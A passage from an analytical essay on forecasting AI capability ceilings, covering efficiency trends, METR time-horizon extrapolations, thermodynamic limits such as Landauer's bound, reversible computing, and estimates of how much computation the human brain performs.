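Better data would still improve forecasts of speed. According to Tadepalli, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress ends in an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But inside information might not resolve the uncertainty. Much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

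### Forecasting particular tasks

The last way around the argument is to forecast performance on particular tasks instead of general intelligence. The conclusion still holds, but it matters less, because many people who ask about capability ceilings want to know when AI will be able to do a specific task.

Forecasts about whether AI will be able to do a specific task don't need a scale of capability. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. People may disagree about what counts as a successor, but the answer doesn't depend on the units used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite this forecast alongside an older one about effective compute. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029,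 and experienced forecasters gave 8%. To check that forecast, someone would first have to decide which systems are equally capable.

Forecasters can also use a trend to estimate when models will be able to do a defined kind of task, without a theory of intelligence. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly six times METR's November figure. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would succeed at half of the month-long, automatically checkable software tasks by about September 2027. With the historical doubling time of 210 days, they would reach that level by about May 2028. In its original study, published in 2025, METR expected AI to be able to automate many such tasks within five years.

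When growth is this fast, errors in the measured horizons don't move these dates very much. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered would shift each date by only about four months.

But a forecast for one kind of task may fail badly for another. Naam inferred from ECI scores that the horizon at 80% reliability would be 26.7 hours for September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). If the internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's would lag Naam's figure by about two years. But the lag seems to be growing, because from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations. A forecast of research at OpenAI should therefore use data about that research.

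Forecasts can also predict capabilities too late. When the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Cotra notes that such projects would take people weeks or months, but they come with unusually precise specifications. Tasks such as choosing a new research direction are at the other extreme, because success may take years to confirm. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to them, as Newsroom America reports, so progress on coding is a poor guide to when AI will do them well.

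Forecasting which tasks AI systems will complete doesn't answer the original question of where their capabilities will stop. A list of tasks, however long, includes only those that somebody has thought of and can describe. If a system eventually completes all of them, the list can't measure further progress, just as a saturated benchmark can't. If it fails some by the forecast date, it may succeed the next year. A task forecast can support the claim that no system will complete a task before 2030, but the claim that no system ever will needs a proof or a physical limit. Researchers have proved a limit for matrix multiplication, but not for running a company or discovering new physics.

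The argument therefore blocks some forecasts and leaves others open.

| Forecast | What it needs | Does the missing curve block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The best ECI score in mid-2027 (about 176 on the earlier trend) | Regular measurements and a steady trend | No |
| When models will do month-long software tasks | A trend on similar tasks | No |
| Whether AI will make algorithmic progress self-sustaining | Elasticities measured on the same scale | No, but the data are poor |
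| The most capable system possible with 10^27 FLOP | A scale above present systems and the efficiency floor | Yes |
| How far that system would surpass human experts | The same, plus a way to compare it with people | Yes |

Sceptics who expect AI to level off near human ability and optimists who expect it to go far beyond that both need the missing information. Optimists can point to years of steady gains, and sceptics to other technologies whose growth slowed, but neither kind of evidence shows how little compute an undiscovered algorithm might need. To set an upper or lower bound on the ceiling, both need evidence that doesn't come from the trend, such as the laws of physics or the example of the human brain.

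## Bounds from physics and from the human brain

Forecasters can bound AI in two ways without measuring intelligence. The laws of physics limit how many operations a computer can perform with a given supply of energy. The human brain has general intelligence, so an estimate of how much computation it performs is also an estimate of how much is enough for human-level ability.

### Landauer's limit

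A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to 0 regardless of what the cell held before. Two possible states of the cell become one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and the computer has to give off heat. At absolute temperature T, the minimum heat for each erased bit is

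E = k × T × ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase one bit is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

The number of arithmetic operations this allows depends on how many bits each one erases. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that an operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits. The intermediate steps erase more, and a standard efficient circuit erases about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication.

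Practical limits are much lower. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum efficiency of ordinary chips. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. To store bits reliably, a transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, and a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The chip also has to charge the wires that carry the results. The estimate is very uncertain, since the range for the transistors alone spans a factor of more than 3,000.

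| One-gigawatt data centre | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Chips of 2025 (8-bit) | 10^22 |
| Estimated limit for ordinary chips (4-bit) | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Landauer's limit, 512 erasures per operation (8-bit) | 7 × 10^26 |
| Landauer's limit, 8 erasures per operation (8-bit) | 4 × 10^28 |

Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years, and getting from 2025 chips to the last row of the table would take about 60 years. The 60-year estimate roughly agrees with *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (Basile and Proesmans, 2024), which reports that computers would reach Landauer's limit by the end of the century at current rates.

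Computers may never reach the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The energy needed seems to grow in proportion to the speed of erasure, and *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that any computation in a finite time has to use more than the minimum. Slowing down may not be enough. In an experiment, *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) found that silicon memory cells stayed above the limit however slowly they erased a bit, because of how that type of memory works.

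### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. An ordinary adder turns 5 and 3 into 8 and discards the inputs, which can't be recovered from the 8 alone because 6 and 2 also add up to 8. A reversible adder keeps the 5 along with the 8, which is enough to recover the 3.

These leftover numbers would soon fill the memory. To avoid erasing them, the computer copies out its final answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state. Carlsmith reports that the extra time and memory are fairly manageable.

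The hardware is a much bigger obstacle. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, uses about a billion times as much energy per operation as the minimum needed to erase one bit. A reversible chip would therefore have to be about a billion times as efficient as the V100 before it used less than that minimum per operation. According to Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, the main difficulty is that reversible devices waste less energy only if they run more slowly. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes the timeline for suitable machines as uncertain.

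Other physical limits would apply even to a reversible computer, but they are too high to be useful for forecasting. Carlsmith cites a calculation that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, and that its memory would then resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

### From operations to abilities

The one-gigawatt data centre would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in a year with 2025 chips, and about 1.4 × 10^36, more than four million times as many, under the most generous version of Landauer's limit. An exhaustive search, whose work doubles with each extra bit of difficulty, could use the increase to solve problems only 22 bits harder, while a better algorithm might use it to do things that no person or machine can do today. Landauer's formula applies equally to both, because it depends only on the temperature and the number of bits erased.

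Measuring efficiency in physical units doesn't provide a measure of general intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes comparing systems by the bits of information they process per joule, but explicitly does not offer this as a universal intelligence score. The comparisons are meaningful only under stated conventions, such as what counts as part of the system.

Genewein and colleagues list limits besides energy. A superintelligent system would still have to wait for experiments it couldn't simulate accurately, such as those on living organisms. Building things takes time and materials, and measurements have finite precision. Some problems also need an impractical amount of computation, although the results showing this usually concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less.

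They nevertheless think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. Developers can copy a trained system exactly, run it faster and share what one copy learns with all the others, and more compute increases each of these advantages. This is a good reason to doubt that the human level is a natural stopping point, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, which they think may depend on diminishing returns or hard limits in scaling effective compute.

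### Whether intelligence itself has a maximum

Intelligence might have an upper limit even with unlimited computation. On the universal intelligence scale that Hutter helped to define, no agent can score higher than AIXI. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers whether this limit rules out an intelligence explosion.

He starts with a world containing only games of noughts and crosses. A perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn, so nothing could play more intelligently than a player who had learned it, however fast it ran. In chess, no practical computer could find the perfect strategy by exhaustive search, so players could keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it.

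Whether such progress looks explosive depends on the scale. Suppose perfect chess play scores I = 1 for intelligence and programs improve steadily from 0.9 towards it. If a researcher reports 1/(1 − I) instead, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100 and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The new score goes to infinity as the programs approach perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.99. But he adds that a tiny advantage could be decisive in competition, as split seconds are in sport.

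In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives a similar example with reliability. The average time between a system's failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%. An infinite METR time horizon would likewise mean only that a system always succeeded at that kind of task. Other systems could still be far more capable, or do the same work with much less computation.

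Hutter doesn't know where people are on the universal intelligence scale. He doubts that we are close to the top but can't rule it out. If we are close, a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensibly so. AIXI's score therefore shows that the scale has a maximum, but not how far above human intelligence that maximum is.

AIXI is also uncomputable, so its score is not the ceiling for any finite computer. Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms can approximate AIXI, but that brute-force approximations need very rapid growth in compute to improve steadily. Ord adds that progress could stop well below the maximum for other reasons. For example, the training data might lack information about some skills, or neural networks might perform much worse than the best possible method using the same compute.

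### Estimating the brain's computation

The brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts.

The method he trusts most uses the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. He estimates that a synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 electrical pulses, or spikes, each second. Neurons can fire much faster, but not all the time, because an average of even 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

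In the simplest model, each arrival needs one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. More complicated models of neurons and learning need more. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

A second method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, then scales up. Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs about a billion calculations a second, which scales to between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells use far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10^16 to 10^20. These estimates differ by a factor of up to 100 million, and Carlsmith gives them less weight.

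He also applied Landauer's limit to the brain. With 20 watts at body temperature, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This would limit the FLOP per second needed to imitate the brain only if the brain erased at least one bit for each of those FLOP. Several experts thought it erased many more than that, but physics alone doesn't require it.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgements about a field with little agreement. Published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP per second, depending on the level of detail. The highest covers the random behaviour of single molecules. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since 1986, but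 when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

The uncertainty about the brain's computing speed also affects comparisons of energy efficiency. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about five times as many as chips in 2025. If it performs 10^17, it achieves 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, slightly more than Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for ordinary chips.

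### A lifetime of learning and a training run

A person of about 32 has lived for a billion seconds. Multiplying Carlsmith's figures by 10^9 gives a rough estimate of the computation needed to produce an educated adult.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 32 years | Compared with a training run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 times less |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 times less |
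| 10^17 | 10^26 | equal |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 10,000 times more |

According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 FLOP. That training may have used many times more computation than a human brain performs while a person grows up, or much less. On the central estimate, a lifetime's worth of brain operations would cost about $1 million at the rental price assumed earlier.

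The calculation assumes that the brain works at the same rate in childhood, adulthood and sleep. It counts everything the brain does, including controlling the body, while a figure for a model's training compute usually covers only the final run. It also treats a person as learning alone, although teachers and books pass on the results of other people's thinking. Similarly, a small model can learn from a larger one whose training compute may not be counted.

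GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the central estimate for a person, and was far less capable than an adult at most kinds of work. Either the training methods of 2020 were much less efficient than human learning, or the brain performs more computation than the central estimate. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

### What the human example proves

Carlsmith's central estimate matches Forethought's figure for a lifetime of learning. If it is right, the efficiency floor for adult human ability is at most about 10^24 FLOP. With the estimate of 10^17 FLOP per second, the bound rises to 10^26 FLOP. In either case the floor could be far lower, because the most efficient method doesn't have to resemble the brain.

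The bound assumes that the algorithm starts with what a newborn has. Nervous systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime figure includes none of that process. But the human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it fits in less than 800 megabytes. If the definition of the floor allows a starting program of this size, it can exclude the search for that program, because the floor covers algorithms that nobody has discovered. A forecast of when developers will find such an algorithm still has to account for the search.

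Groups of people extend the bound a little further. Suppose 10,000 experts work on a problem for ten years. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, their brains would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP during the work, and educating them separately would add 10^28. So about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP is enough to match what such a group can achieve.

Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years. No person or organisation has reached that level, so the human example gives no upper bound on the computation it would need. The next step above the best human groups might need twice as much computation or a trillion times as much.

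### Ranking animals and neural networks

Some people have included other animals to get more than one data point. One ranking covers eight brains or parts of brains and nine neural networks. It multiplies the operations each system performs per second by the time that system spends learning, on the hypothesis that general capability rises with the total.

| System | Operations during learning |
|---|---|
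| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

The ranking puts the animals in a plausible order, and better neural networks usually have higher totals. Its author considers the fit strong and expects hundreds more examples to give essentially the same result. Extending the trend in training compute suggested that AI would match human intelligence between 2026 and 2032.

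Evolution is a larger problem for this ranking than for the human bound, because its contribution differs between systems. A foal can walk within hours of birth, after very little learning. In the ranking's defence, a genome can store only a small fraction of what a large brain learns. But a small amount of information can save a lot of computation if it describes a good way to learn. Part of an animal's advantage over another animal, or over a neural network, may therefore come from a better starting point.

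Nobody gave these systems a common test either, so the ranking relies on people's impressions of how intelligent each one is, which are much clearer for a worm and a human than for a cat and VPT. Supporters and critics of the comparison each choose a task that favours their own answer. Supporters argue that a cat connected to Minecraft could not learn to make diamond tools. Critics reply that VPT can't do most of what a cat does, and that skill at one game is not general intelligence.

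Some exceptions also need separate explanations. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cerebral cortex as a person, and may have more synapses. The proposed reasons it isn't more intelligent than us are that it matures faster and has less to learn from in the open ocean. Both are reasonable, but if every exception gets its own explanation, the ranking becomes hard to disprove.

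A clearer counterexample is that a ranking by computation alone would put GPT-3 level with gpt-oss-20b, which is far more capable. Such a ranking misses the gains in capability that come from better algorithms. It also has no animals above the human level, where forecasters of capability ceilings would most need points of comparison.
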